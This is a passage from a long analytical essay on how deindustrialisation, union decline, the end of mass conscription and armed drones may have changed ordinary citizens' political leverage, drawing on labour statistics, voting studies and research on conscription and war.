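André Gorz, an Austrian-born writer in Paris, went furthest. Gorz (1982) wrote in *Farewell to the Working Class* that "a society based on mass unemployment" was already coming into being. He expected a shrinking core to keep secure jobs while most people moved between temporary work and unemployment. He called this majority a "non-class" because they did not think of themselves as workers, and he thought they wanted "the power no longer to function as a worker". *The Working Class after the recession*, a hostile reply from the socialist left, distinguishes him from Hobsbawm, who admitted that most people still lived on wages. Gorz's forecast is right only if stable employment became the exception.

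### Factories, unions and strikes since 1970

The share of jobs in industry (manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities) has roughly halved in most rich countries. Union density, the share of employees who belong to a trade union, has also fallen, but much less evenly. The figures below are rounded percentages from OECD and national series. The recent job figures are from about 2023, and the recent union figures are from between 2019 and 2025. The early German figures are for West Germany.

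| Country | Industry's share of jobs, 1970 | Recent | Union density, 1980 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| Britain | 45 | 18 | 52 | 22 |
| Germany | 49 | 27 | 35 | 14 |
| France | 39 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| Italy | 39 | 27 | 50 | 32 |
| Sweden | 38 | 18 | 78 | 67 |
| Japan | 36 | 24 | 31 | 16 |

American unions had 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10.0 per cent of employees, down from 17.7 million and 20.1 per cent in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Nearly half of members now work for the government. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* reports a membership rate of 32.9 per cent in the public sector and 5.9 per cent in the private sector.

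Strikes fell further than union membership. Britain lost about 13 million working days a year to strikes in the 1970s and under half a million a year in the 2010s. The United States averaged 289 strikes or lockouts of at least a thousand workers a year in the 1970s and 15 a year in the 2010s. Strikes have since revived somewhat. Britain lost about five million days between the middle of 2022 and the end of 2023, as prices rose faster than pay, and the United States had 31 large stoppages in 2024.

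The early figures in these series count against Marcuse. Four years after his book, millions of French workers walked out in the largest strike in the country's history, and Italy lost nearly 38 million working days to strikes in 1969. He had noted the militant labour movements in France and Italy, but expected technical progress to prevail there too. The French strike ended with a rise of about a third in the minimum wage and a landslide for de Gaulle's party, which is close to what he would have predicted. But his explanation does not fit the later decline in strikes. The average hourly pay of ordinary American workers, after inflation, stayed below its 1973 peak for more than forty years. If comfort had been keeping workers quiet, they should have become more restless once it stopped growing, but they struck less and less. After 1979, governments in Britain and the United States also began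 attacking the welfare state and the unions, which he had expected them to accept.

Gorz overestimated how many people would be unemployed or in temporary work. Unemployment across the OECD countries was about 5 per cent in 2025, the share of working-age people with jobs was close to a record, and only about one employee in eight was on a temporary contract. His forecast was closer to the truth in Spain, where unemployment reached 26 per cent in 2013 and a quarter of employees were still temporary in 2021. The government then restricted temporary contracts, and within two years the share fell to about a sixth. Employers had been using those contracts because the law allowed it, not because technology had made them necessary.

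Bell correctly forecast that manufacturing's share of jobs would fall, but it fell more slowly than he expected. Manufacturing still provided about 13 per cent of American payroll jobs in 2000, and provides about 8 per cent now.

Hobsbawm's warning proved the most accurate. British union membership was still rising when he gave the lecture and peaked at about 13 million in 1979. In the winter of 1978–79, strikes by public employees left rubbish in the streets and, in Liverpool, the dead unburied. Voters elected Margaret Thatcher that May.

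### How much technology explains

Technology is the best explanation for the fall in industrial jobs. Factories produced more with fewer workers, and households spent more of their growing income on services. Industry's share of employment fell steeply even in Germany and Japan, which sold far more manufactured goods abroad than they bought, so foreign competition cannot be the main reason. Trade did add to the losses in some places. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Robots probably matter less than people assume, since Germany has more of them per factory worker than the United States and also a larger share of its workers in industry.

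But fewer factory jobs explain surprisingly little of the decline of unions. In 1983 factories employed about 27 per cent of American private-sector workers, and 27.8 per cent of factory workers were union members, against 12.7 per cent in the rest of private business. Together that made 16.8 per cent. Factories now have about 12 per cent of private-sector workers. If membership rates had stayed as they were in 1983 and only the mix of jobs had changed, private density would be

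$$0.12 \times 27.8 + 0.88 \times 12.7 \approx 14.5$$

per cent. It is 5.9 per cent. So the shift out of factories accounts for about 2.3 of the 10.9 points lost, or roughly a fifth. Most of the loss happened inside each sector, and even in manufacturing only about 8 per cent of workers belonged to a union in 2024.

This rough calculation understates the effect of machines. A company can weaken a union by threatening to automate or move a plant, without cutting any jobs. New techniques also let new companies avoid unions altogether. American steelmakers such as Nucor built much smaller, non-union mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces, and took business from the old unionised mills.

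Law and politics explain why union density diverged so much between countries with the same technology. Canada and the United States had about the same union density in the early 1960s, but Canada's is now nearly three times as high. Several Canadian provinces recognise a union once enough workers have signed cards, whereas American employers can usually campaign against it before a vote. A 1938 Supreme Court ruling also allows American employers to replace strikers permanently, while Quebec banned replacement workers in 1977.

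Sudden changes in the law give the clearest evidence that policy reduced union membership independently of technology, because technology did not change as abruptly. New Zealand abolished its system of national wage awards and union privileges in 1991, and the share of employees in unions fell from over 40 per cent to about 20 within five years. In Sweden, where unions run most of the unemployment insurance funds, the government raised the funds' fees in 2007, and the share fell from 77 to 71 per cent in two years. The cause of Britain's decline in the 1980s is more disputed. Richard Freeman and Jeffrey Pelletier (1990) attributed nearly all of it to Thatcher's laws, while other economists give more weight to unemployment, which passed three million.

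British coal shows how the causes worked together. Miners' strikes cut the electricity supply in 1972 and 1974, and the second led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election that he lost. Thatcher's government prepared for the next strike by stockpiling coal at power stations and burning much more oil. When the miners struck in March 1984, many in Nottinghamshire kept working, thousands of police kept the pits open, and the electricity supply continued until the strike collapsed a year later. Oil-fired power stations made the country less dependent on the miners, but ministers still had to plan for the strike, pay for it and hold out for a year.

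A workforce can gain leverage as it shrinks. Containers eliminated most dock work from the 1960s on, but the remaining dockers handle almost all the cargo. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed the American ports from Maine to Texas, and after three days the employers offered a 62 per cent raise over six years. The contract they signed in 2025 also limited automation.

### Usmani's measure of the power to disrupt

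It is harder to establish whether any of this matters for democracy. In 2018 the sociologist Adaner Usmani tested the question statistically in the *American Journal of Sociology*, using data on countries over about 150 years. He estimated how much disruption ordinary people could cause by the share who worked in industries such as manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where a stoppage quickly hurts other businesses. He also measured the power of landlords, and followed each country over time so that fixed differences between countries would not drive the result. He found that democracy advanced where the capacity to disrupt grew, and that strong landlords held it back. In a 2019 summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Democracy and the Class Struggle*, he traced democracy to "the capacity of the poor to disrupt the routines of the rich".

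If he is right, economic growth made countries democratic partly because it put workers in places where they could disrupt the economy. *Democracy's Morbid Symptoms* (2019), an essay in the socialist journal *Catalyst*, concludes that democracy's recent troubles are really a crisis of the working class.

There are good reasons to be cautious about going that far. Usmani counts workers in industries where strikes could do damage, so a unionised port counts the same as an equally large one where the police arrest organisers. China has over a hundred million factory workers but no independent unions and no democracy. Industry also tends to develop alongside cities and schools, which makes their effects hard to separate even with data on this many countries.

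The larger problem is that democracy may survive without a force that helped to build it. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, who argued in 1992 that organised workers helped to build democracy, later described that study, in Democracy and Autocracy, as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age". Industry's share of jobs has roughly halved in most rich countries, yet they still hold competitive elections. Hungary kept nearly a third of its workers in industry, among the highest shares in Europe, but its democracy deteriorated badly after 2010. Fewer than one in ten Hungarian employees belonged to a union, which suggests that organisation matters more than the number of factory workers.

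### Workers who still vote

The main reply to all these forecasts is that workers are still numerous and can still vote, even though they lost their unions. Parties still compete for their support, but the old link between workers and the left has largely gone. In 1964 about 64 per cent of British manual workers voted Labour, against 22 per cent of everyone else. In 2019, according to the pollster YouGov, Labour won 33 per cent of working-class voters and the same share of middle-class voters, while the Conservatives won 48 per cent of working-class voters.

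*Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right* (2022), by Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty, combines surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1960s, the most educated tenth of voters and the highest-paid tenth were each more than ten percentage points less likely than other voters to vote for the left. High earners still lean right, but in nearly every country the most educated have moved steadily to the left and people with little schooling have moved away from it. Ireland and Portugal are the main exceptions. The paper links the change partly to new parties that compete over immigration and the environment.

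Bell was right that the conflict between labour and employers would stop organising politics. Touraine was right that education would become a political dividing line, but he expected technicians and graduates to lead the rebellion against those who hold knowledge. The people rebelling are often less educated workers who vote for the nationalist right, and the technicians and graduates are on the other side.

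Working-class voters can decide elections. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 by taking Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, three states full of old factory towns, by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Joe Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on China, subsidised new factories, and in September 2023 became the first sitting president to join a picket line. Governments have also kept paying for people whose labour they need less. Social spending across the OECD rose from about 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 21 per cent in 2024, though much of the rise goes to pensioners and health care.

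Workers' votes do carry less weight when unions decline, however. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson (2018) compared neighbouring American counties on either side of a state border, where one state had passed a "right-to-work" law that lets employees in unionised workplaces avoid paying the union. The laws cut turnout by two to three percentage points and the Democrats' share of the vote by about 3.5 points. They also reduced the number of candidates from working-class jobs. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2021) found that members of Congress from districts with more union members voted more in line with what their poorer constituents wanted.

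Scholars dispute how little influence ordinary people still have. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policies in the United States and found that, once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of organised interests, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect on what the government did. Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent agreed on nearly 90 per cent of the proposals, and that when they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53 per cent of the time. These figures are better evidence that the middle class has influence than that the poor do.

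The working class has more clearly lost power at work. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in American wage inequality from 1973 to 2007 to the decline of unions. The voters who swung the Midwest got tariffs and much attention, but manufacturing employed only slightly more people in 2025 than in 2016, and most of its workers still had no union.

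Of the economic forecasts that came partly true, the decline of organised labour is therefore the strongest case. Employers and governments need industrial workers less, and workers have lost much of their bargaining power. But technology caused only part of this decline, governments still depend on wage earners for much of their tax revenue, and workers kept their votes. Over the same decades, most of these countries also stopped conscripting young men, which had given governments another reason to listen to them.

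## The end of mass conscription and citizens' bargaining power

The best-known theory of why soldiers gain power comes from the sociologist Stanislav Andreski. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. He called this share the military participation ratio.

*Stanislav Andreski* (Liberty and Power, 2005) quotes Andreski's view that the only irreducible kind of power is "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence". He thought economic power derived from it. Like Quigley, he expected a small class of fighters with expensive weapons to dominate everyone else. A state that needs most of its men to fight has to arm people it might otherwise exploit and offer them something so that they fight willingly.

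Andreski's theory implies that ordinary people lose power as armies shrink. About 1.8 per cent of Americans were in uniform in 1968 and about 0.4 per cent are now, measured against the total population, as in Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026). Andreski himself expected states to go on mobilising broad sections of their people, but he thought inequality would grow anyway, probably because he saw a second influence, which he called the facility of suppression. He wrote that better transport and the superiority of organised troops over unarmed civilians would make it "fairly easy" to suppress the population of the whole world. The two influences can work in opposite directions, so the theory fits almost any outcome unless someone measures both.

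Most of Andreski's evidence came from older societies. In Ankole, now part of Uganda, the cattle-herding Hima conquered the farming Iru, made them pay tribute and gave them no political rights. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) cites Andreski's survey for the finding that costlier weapons and training tended to reduce the military participation ratio and increase the warriors' privileges. Its model produces the same pattern without any bargaining. Warriors and peasants each have children until their income just covers the cost of replacing themselves. Warriors' children cost more because they need weapons and training, so warriors end up richer and fewer. If the peasants get a larger share of the crop, they have more children, and their income per head falls back to where it was.

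If this argument is right, Andreski's ancient and medieval cases may reflect population growth more than bargaining power, and may offer little evidence about conscripts in industrial countries.

### What mass war may have won

Richard Titmuss, who wrote an official history of Britain's wartime social services, applied the idea to the welfare state in a 1955 lecture, *War and social policy*. He described how the government's concern widened in stages as wars grew. It worried first about how many men it had, then about how fit they were. After the Boer War, when army doctors turned away many recruits, it worried about the health of the population that recruits came from. School meals followed in 1906 and school medical inspections in 1907. In the Second World War civilians were part of the war effort too, and the share of schoolchildren eating school dinners rose from about one in thirty in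 1940 to one in three in 1945.

Titmuss also thought shared danger made the services less humiliating to use. In a passage reprinted in *Welfare and Wellbeing*, he pointed out that bombs were as likely to hit the rich as the poor, so officials had to drop their belief that only the poor would need help after losing their homes. The historian Vaudagna quotes Titmuss's conclusion that the growth in the government's concern for people's health since the 1930s was "little short of remarkable".

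Saville, a Marxist historian writing in 1957, credited the welfare state to workers' struggles, industry's need for a productive labour force, and property owners' recognition that political security required concessions. All three explanations depend on ordinary people's bargaining power too. He and Titmuss disagreed mainly about whether governments needed people more as workers or as participants in war. Other countries' histories fit Saville's account better. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance in peacetime, in 1883, and Sweden built one of the largest welfare states without fighting in either world war.

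The evidence is stronger for taxes. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. France's parliament passed the country's first income tax in July 1914, with a top rate of 2 per cent. In 1920 a chamber with a large right-wing majority that included many veterans raised it to 50 per cent. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage explain these increases by an argument that people made at the time, often under the slogan "conscription of wealth". They argued that if the state could make poor men risk their lives, it could also tax the rich heavily, especially those who were profiting from arms production.

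In a 2012 study, Scheve and Stasavage compared inheritance taxes in nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000, before and after some of them mobilised mass armies. The countries that mobilised raised their top rates much more than those that did not. They found little sign that extending the vote had the same effect, although a poor majority with the vote might be expected to tax the rich. The cost of war does not by itself explain the higher rates, because governments could have raised all the money from ordinary taxpayers.

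There is a clear theory of why conscription would lead elites to extend the vote, but the evidence is patchier. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni (2008) modelled a ruling elite that needs conscripts to fight hard against a foreign enemy. The elite can promise them a share of the country's wealth after the war, but, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they may not believe the promise unless they also get the vote. The difference is that the threat to the elite comes from a foreign army rather than a revolt. Democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is slight, the elite need not concede anything. If it is severe, the elite will keep its promises without giving up power, because breaking them would be too dangerous.

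Britain fits Ticchi and Vindigni's argument well. In 1918 it extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, to many women over 30, and to men of 19 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of 19 and 20 for Vietnam. But they offer historical examples, not a statistical test, and there are plenty of counterexamples. Prussia made military service universal in 1814 and kept a voting system weighted by wealth until 1918. About 370,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and southern states kept preventing nearly all their Black citizens from voting.

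Levy, an Israeli scholar of the military, would attribute the last case to what he calls convertibility, a group's ability to turn its military service into rights in civilian life. He thinks five variables affect it, and the participation ratio is only one of them. This usefully corrects Andreski, because soldiers with no organisation or allies at home have little to bargain with once the war is over.

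### What made armies grow and shrink

All these theories treat the size of armies as a cause. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied what determined army size. They assembled data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, including each only while it was a great power, so the Netherlands drops out in 1713 and China enters in 1949. They counted troops under national command, excluding reserves, colonial troops and police.

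Two dates mark technologies that they expected to matter. In 1859 France became the first country to make heavy military use of railways, during a campaign in Italy. By about 1970 cruise missiles had become accurate enough to be useful. The third date, 1789, tests the rival theory that the French Revolution created mass armies through the idea of the nation in arms. The basic equation is

$$M_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 D^{1789}_t + \beta_2 D^{1859}_t + \beta_3 D^{1970}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

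where $M_{it}$ is the size of country $i$'s military in year $t$, or its share of the population. Each $D$ is 0 before its date and 1 from then on, $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a country, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. They used only years of war, 443 in all. In the 2013 version of their paper, Onorato and colleagues estimated these changes:

| From | Soldiers | Share of population |
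|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 | +0.3 points |
| 1859 | +2,031,000 | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 | −2.0 points |

The 1789 changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The rise after 1859 more than doubled the share of people in uniform, which had averaged 1.6 per cent in eighteenth-century wars. The fall after 1970 reversed almost all of that rise.

Armies grew because railways could carry their food. Soldiers could walk to battle, but before railways they mostly had to live off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. France raised 732,000 soldiers in 1794, about 2.7 per cent of its population and twice its previous peak. Its army in 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's at its peak.

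To check whether railways were responsible for the rise in army size, Onorato and colleagues added the length of each country's track to the equation. Each extra thousand kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and the estimated jump in 1859 shrank by nine-tenths. Governments that expected war tended to nationalise their railways rather than build more, which makes it less likely that plans for large armies caused the railway building. Comparing Britain's army with its navy provides another check, because ships did not depend on railways. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by about 150 per cent and the army by more than 1,200 per cent.

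Nationalism may have made people more willing to serve, but it seems to have increased the number of troops only once trains could supply them. Countries with longer railways were also more likely to have universal conscription, though not the earlier kinds that let the rich buy substitutes. Democracies mobilised 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of their population than other countries. This is what Ticchi and Vindigni would expect, but people who already had the vote may simply have been more willing to fight.

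The result for missiles is much weaker, as Onorato and colleagues warn. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are excluded. The researchers could not show that countries acquired missiles for reasons unrelated to army size. They got similar results when they replaced cruise missiles with nuclear weapons, so they could not tell which weapon mattered. Countries with cruise missiles were also not significantly less likely to use conscription, and a decline in conscription is the change that matters most for citizens' bargaining power.

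Individual countries' decisions also fit poorly with the missile explanation. Britain decided in 1957 to end conscription, well before the missiles worked, because it wanted to save money and was relying on its nuclear bombs. The United States ended it after the Vietnam War made it deeply unpopular. According to Konstantinidis, Britain, the United States and similar democracies returned to professional armies once the threat to their security eased. Germany suspended conscription only in 2011, twenty years after the Soviet Union dissolved, during a round of spending cuts.

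### Before and after the draft

If conscription gave people bargaining power, they should have lost something when it ended. The table gives rounded figures for four countries around the year each ended conscription and in the early 2020s. Social spending is a percentage of national income, for the nearest year with data. The Gini index measures income inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one household has it all. The American index uses income before tax, so it is higher than it would be if calculated the way the European ones are.

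| Country | Conscription ended | Social spending | Top income tax rate | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 10 → 21 | 89 → 45 | 26 → 35 |
| United States | 1973 | 10 → 20 | 70 → 37 | 40 → 49 |
| France | 2001 | 28 → 31 | 53 → 45 | 29 → 30 |
| Germany | 2011 | 26 → 28 | 45 → 45 | 29 → 30 |

None of the four countries took the vote away from young men after it stopped drafting them. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, and Germany let 16-year-olds vote in the 2024 European elections. Several American states have made it harder to register or vote, but those laws mostly affect poor and minority voters, regardless of whether they would have been drafted.

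Social spending rose in all four countries, again mostly on pensions and health care. Canada has had no conscription since 1945 but introduced national health insurance in the 1960s, so a country can build a welfare state without drafting soldiers.

The tax and inequality figures seem to fit Andreski's theory better, but the timing is wrong. In the late 1970s, inequality in Britain was lower than when conscription ended, and the top tax rate on earnings was 83 per cent. Margaret Thatcher cut the rate to 60 per cent in 1979 and 40 per cent in 1988, and most of the rise in inequality came in the 1980s. Germany cut its top rate from 53 to 42 per cent between 1999 and 2005, while it was still drafting men. Sweden still had conscription when it abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, and it did not bring the tax back when it restored conscription. Israel, which drafts women as well as men, abolished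 its tax on estates in 1981.

Over the same years, unions shrank, governments loosened controls on banks and capital, and voters elected parties that wanted lower taxes. Most of these changes came earlier and went further in Britain and the United States than in France and Germany. Those two countries also ended conscription earlier, so comparing the four cannot separate the causes.

One reading of this record is that rights outlast the need that helped to win them. In the models of Ticchi and Vindigni and of Acemoglu and Robinson, the vote is supposed to have this effect. Welfare programmes also create groups that defend them. The political scientist Paul Pierson showed in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that Reagan and Thatcher cut much less than they had hoped, largely because pensioners and other recipients resisted.

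In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue that the strongest argument for very high tax rates was that the rich owed something to people who had fought, and that politicians gradually became unable to use it as the world wars receded and armies shrank. Citizens may also have lost bargaining power in Congress as fewer of its members had served in the military. About three-quarters were veterans in the early 1970s, and fewer than one in five are now.

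Their argument depends on mass war, so the tax cuts that Germany and Sweden made under peacetime conscription don't refute it. But then the need for mass mobilization ended in 1945, and the high tax rates lasted more than thirty years longer. A theory that allows a thirty-year delay for taxes, and a longer one for pensions and the vote, is hard to disprove. So far the record supports erosion only for taxes on the rich. Rulers came to need far fewer soldiers, but people kept their votes and most of their benefits, so this report scores the prediction that follows from Andreski's theory as a partial hit.

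Ending the draft also gave some people more leverage. A government that cannot compel young men to serve has to pay them enough to join, and in 1971 Congress roughly doubled the basic pay of new recruits to prepare for a volunteer army. The army still fell short of recruits in its early years. According to *Exploring the Nexus of Military and Society at a 50-Year Milestone*, women filled a crucial gap. Under conscription they had been limited to 2 per cent of the force, and by 2022 they made up 15.6 per cent. But these people bargained as employees, so they could ask for better pay and careers but hardly for a say in policy. Margulies (2024) thinks the size of the military relative to society is an overlooked factor in whether a draft also makes leaders more cautious about going to war.

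### Conscription returns to Europe

Russia's attacks on Ukraine reversed the trend away from conscription. Lithuania restored conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Denmark made women subject to its draft lottery in July 2025 and lengthened service from four months to eleven. Croatia's parliament voted that October to bring back two months of compulsory training from 2026. Counting Croatia, ten members of the European Union had some form of conscription, including Finland, Austria and Greece, which had never given it up.

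The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that precision weapons have not made large armies useless. Both sides have cruise missiles and Russia has nuclear weapons, yet in January 2025 President Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000, roughly 2.5 per cent of the population. That is a larger share than the great powers averaged in the wars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to figures that Onorato and colleagues compiled for the years up to 2000.

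Most of the new European schemes are small by comparison. Sweden assesses a whole year group of about 100,000 people and trains around 8,000, mostly those who want to serve. Other governments have tried to avoid compulsion. Germany's new law, in force since January 2026, requires men born from 2008 onwards to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve and, from mid-2027, to attend a medical examination. Nobody has to serve unless the Bundestag passes another law.

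Governments are mainly offering recruits money.

- Germany pays volunteers about €2,600 a month before tax, and contributes to the cost of a driving licence for those who serve at least a year.
- France announced a ten-month voluntary service in November 2025, with at least €800 a month plus food and lodging. It planned for 3,000 volunteers in 2026 and 50,000 a year by 2035.
- Belgium offered about €2,000 a month after tax for a voluntary year starting in September 2026.
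- Croatia pays its conscripts about €1,100 a month and gives them an advantage in applying for public jobs.
- Ukraine, which does not mobilise men under 25, began offering those aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias (about $24,000) for a year's service in February 2025, along with free university tuition and an interest-free mortgage.

None of these governments has offered new political rights, probably because their recruits can already vote. Young people have used the influence they have to resist. German pupils went on strike in dozens of cities on the day the Bundestag passed the law, and the Social Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, had already blocked a plan to start selecting men by lottery immediately. But voters under 30 make up only about 13 per cent of the German electorate, while those over 60 make up about 42 per cent. An older majority can vote for conscription without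 risking service themselves, which weakens the link between being needed as a soldier and having political influence. In Switzerland, where men must serve, 84 per cent of voters in November 2025 rejected a proposal to extend the duty to women and add civilian kinds of service.

The war has not so far led Ukraine to conscript wealth through higher tax rates on the rich. In December 2024 the government raised a flat levy on personal income from 1.5 to 5 per cent, which the rich pay at the same rate as nearly everyone else. Western aid covers much of the civilian budget, which reduces the pressure to tax the rich, and tax policy could still change before the war ends. Ukraine has postponed elections under martial law. But in July 2025, when parliament put two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, crowds protested in Kyiv and other cities, and parliament reversed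 the change nine days after the vote. The European Union had also objected, so pressure from soldiers and their families does not fully explain the reversal.

Russia has paid people to fight without conceding any rights. After it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government has since relied mainly on volunteers, and by July 2024 the city of Moscow was offering a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000. Many of the volunteers come from poor regions where the bonus is worth several years' wages. The money has made their families richer but given them no more say in how Russia is governed, as we would expect from Acemoglu and Robinson's model when a ruler can afford to keep paying.

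Recruiting at these prices is expensive even for rich countries, and Europe has fewer young people every year. Governments therefore have a strong reason to look for weapons that let them fight with fewer soldiers.

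## Drones and the public's restraint on war

Armed drones seem to suit governments that want to depend less on their citizens in war, because the pilot can sit thousands of miles from the target and survive the loss of the aircraft. One forecast is that states will need far fewer soldiers. Another is that leaders who don't risk their own citizens' lives will no longer need those citizens' agreement to go to war. One forecast could prove right without the other, since a president could use drones to fight small wars without asking anyone, while a country fighting for survival still drafted every man it could find.

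### Kant's argument and its modern forms

The forecast that drones would weaken the public's restraint on war comes from an old argument for representative government. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant reasoned that citizens whose consent is necessary for war will be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game", because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting, so he can go to war for trivial reasons. If Kant was right, a weapon that spares a country's own soldiers should make its citizens less cautious and its leaders freer to go to war.

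Kant also saw that rulers could avoid the public's restraint on war without any new weapon. He wanted to abolish standing armies, which were always ready to fight, and to forbid governments from borrowing for war, because easy credit made war easy to start.

The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff applied the argument to NATO's 78-day bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, in which the alliance had no combat deaths. In *Virtual War* (2000), he worried that citizens who experience a war only as a spectacle will not care enough to control what their governments do in it.

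In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, the American defence analyst Peter Singer (2012) thought drones had removed "the last political barriers to war". Other barriers had already gone, since fewer than 0.5 per cent of American adults served on active duty, Congress had last declared war in 1942, and the government no longer sold war bonds. With drones, politicians did not even have to face the families of dead soldiers. Singer supported most of the strikes themselves, but objected that the CIA had carried out more than 300 in Pakistan since 2004 without Congress voting on the campaign. Presidents could cite Congress's September 2001 authorisation of force against those responsible for the attacks on New York and Washington, but Congress never separately decided whether it should cover years of bombing in Pakistan.

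The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call the problem a moral hazard, a term from insurance for the temptation to take more risks when someone else bears the losses. In drone warfare, foreigners bear most of the losses.

### Did the draft ever hold leaders back?

All these writers assume that the risk to a country's own people once restrained its leaders. Conscription should show this most clearly, because it spreads the risk to people who did not choose it. Surveys support part of the argument. Margulies notes that people in democracies consistently support a war less when they know conscripts will fight it, and that a draft changes opinion most among likely draftees and their parents. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied the 1969 Vietnam draft lottery and found that young men whose low numbers made them likely to be called up turned against the war more than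 men with safe numbers.

Margulies then tested whether leaders responded, using data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011. He compared how often states started disputes, by threatening, displaying or using force against another state, in years with and without conscription. He controlled for fixed differences between countries, trends common to all of them, and factors such as recent wars and the number of neighbours. Neither conscription nor volunteer service was associated with fewer disputes, and the result was the same when he looked only at democracies.

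He also asked whether a draft matters more when the army is large. In his estimate for disputes that went as far as the use of force, a draft changes a state's chance of starting at least one in a given year by

$$0.045 - 5.66M$$

where $M$ is the military participation ratio, written as a fraction. At the American level of about 0.005, this is an increase of nearly two percentage points. It becomes a reduction once about 0.8 per cent of the population is in uniform, but the difference between conscript and volunteer armies is too uncertain to count until about 4 per cent. In more than 97 per cent of cases, the ratio was 3 per cent or lower. Margulies's own prediction for the United States in 2011 was a 22 per cent chance of starting a forceful dispute without a draft and 24.5 per cent with one. The margins of error are more than ten points either way.

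One reason may be that drafts reach fewer people than the argument supposes. About a fifth of the 11 million Americans who served between 1964 and 1973 were drafted, and more than 57 per cent of eligible men legally avoided service. Black men were much less likely to get deferments, so families with political connections faced less risk.

The finding is weaker than it looks. As Margulies acknowledges, a state that expects a war is likely both to draft soldiers and to start disputes, which would hide any restraining effect. Crain and Crain (2023), in *Military Conscription and Armed Conflicts*, found nearly the opposite, that conscription cut the likelihood of armed conflict by about half in a large sample of countries over four decades. Margulies's data also cover only disputes between states, and the United States has mostly used armed drones against rebels and terrorist groups. The evidence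 does not show that the restraint was imaginary, but it gives little reason to think it was strong. American troops fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, and about 2,400 of them died, before a president withdrew them.

### What Americans say about drone strikes

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested the claim about public opinion in an experiment. Each participant read a randomly chosen version of a mock news story in which al Qaeda had set up camps in Yemen to attack American targets. The United States planned to attack the camps with drones in one version, piloted aircraft in another, and paratroopers in another. Participants rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again on 1,202 people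 recruited online.

Support was high for every kind of attack. Readers preferred both drones and piloted aircraft to paratroopers, but did not clearly prefer drones to piloted aircraft. In the representative sample, the odds of choosing the strongest endorsement were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones, allowing for age, party and other characteristics. In the online sample they were about 35 per cent lower. People expected far fewer American casualties from drones than from paratroopers, but thought the two about equally likely to succeed and about equally likely to kill civilians. That suggests the safety of American troops explains the preference.

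These differences are real but small, and they appear only when the alternative is sending troops. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because Americans already regarded airstrikes as safe, since recent enemies had rarely shot down a piloted aircraft. If so, air superiority had weakened the public's restraint on war before drones existed.

They also tested for moral hazard by varying whether a peaceful solution looked available. If drones made people reckless, participants would have stayed more willing to attack by drone than by other means even when diplomacy might work. Instead, support changed in much the same way for all three kinds of attack. In another of their experiments, support fell as civilian deaths became more likely, so some Americans also take harm to foreigners into account.

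Even the modest preference for drones over troops may partly reflect what people assume about the war. Leaders tend to choose drones where the ground is especially dangerous, so people told that a government has chosen drones may imagine a different war from people told that it has chosen troops. In three further experiments, reported in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), Walsh and a colleague told people that the weather had decided the choice, and support for drones and for ground troops was the same.

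These opinion experiments measured people's first reaction to a hypothetical attack on al Qaeda, which Americans were especially willing to fight. They cannot measure how long people would support a war once Americans started dying in it. More importantly, they cannot test Singer's complaint, which was that governments with drones don't have to ask the public at all.

### When is a war not "hostilities"?

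In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is meant to make presidents seek Congress's approval for military action. It requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to stop after sixty days unless Congress approves, but it does not define "hostilities".

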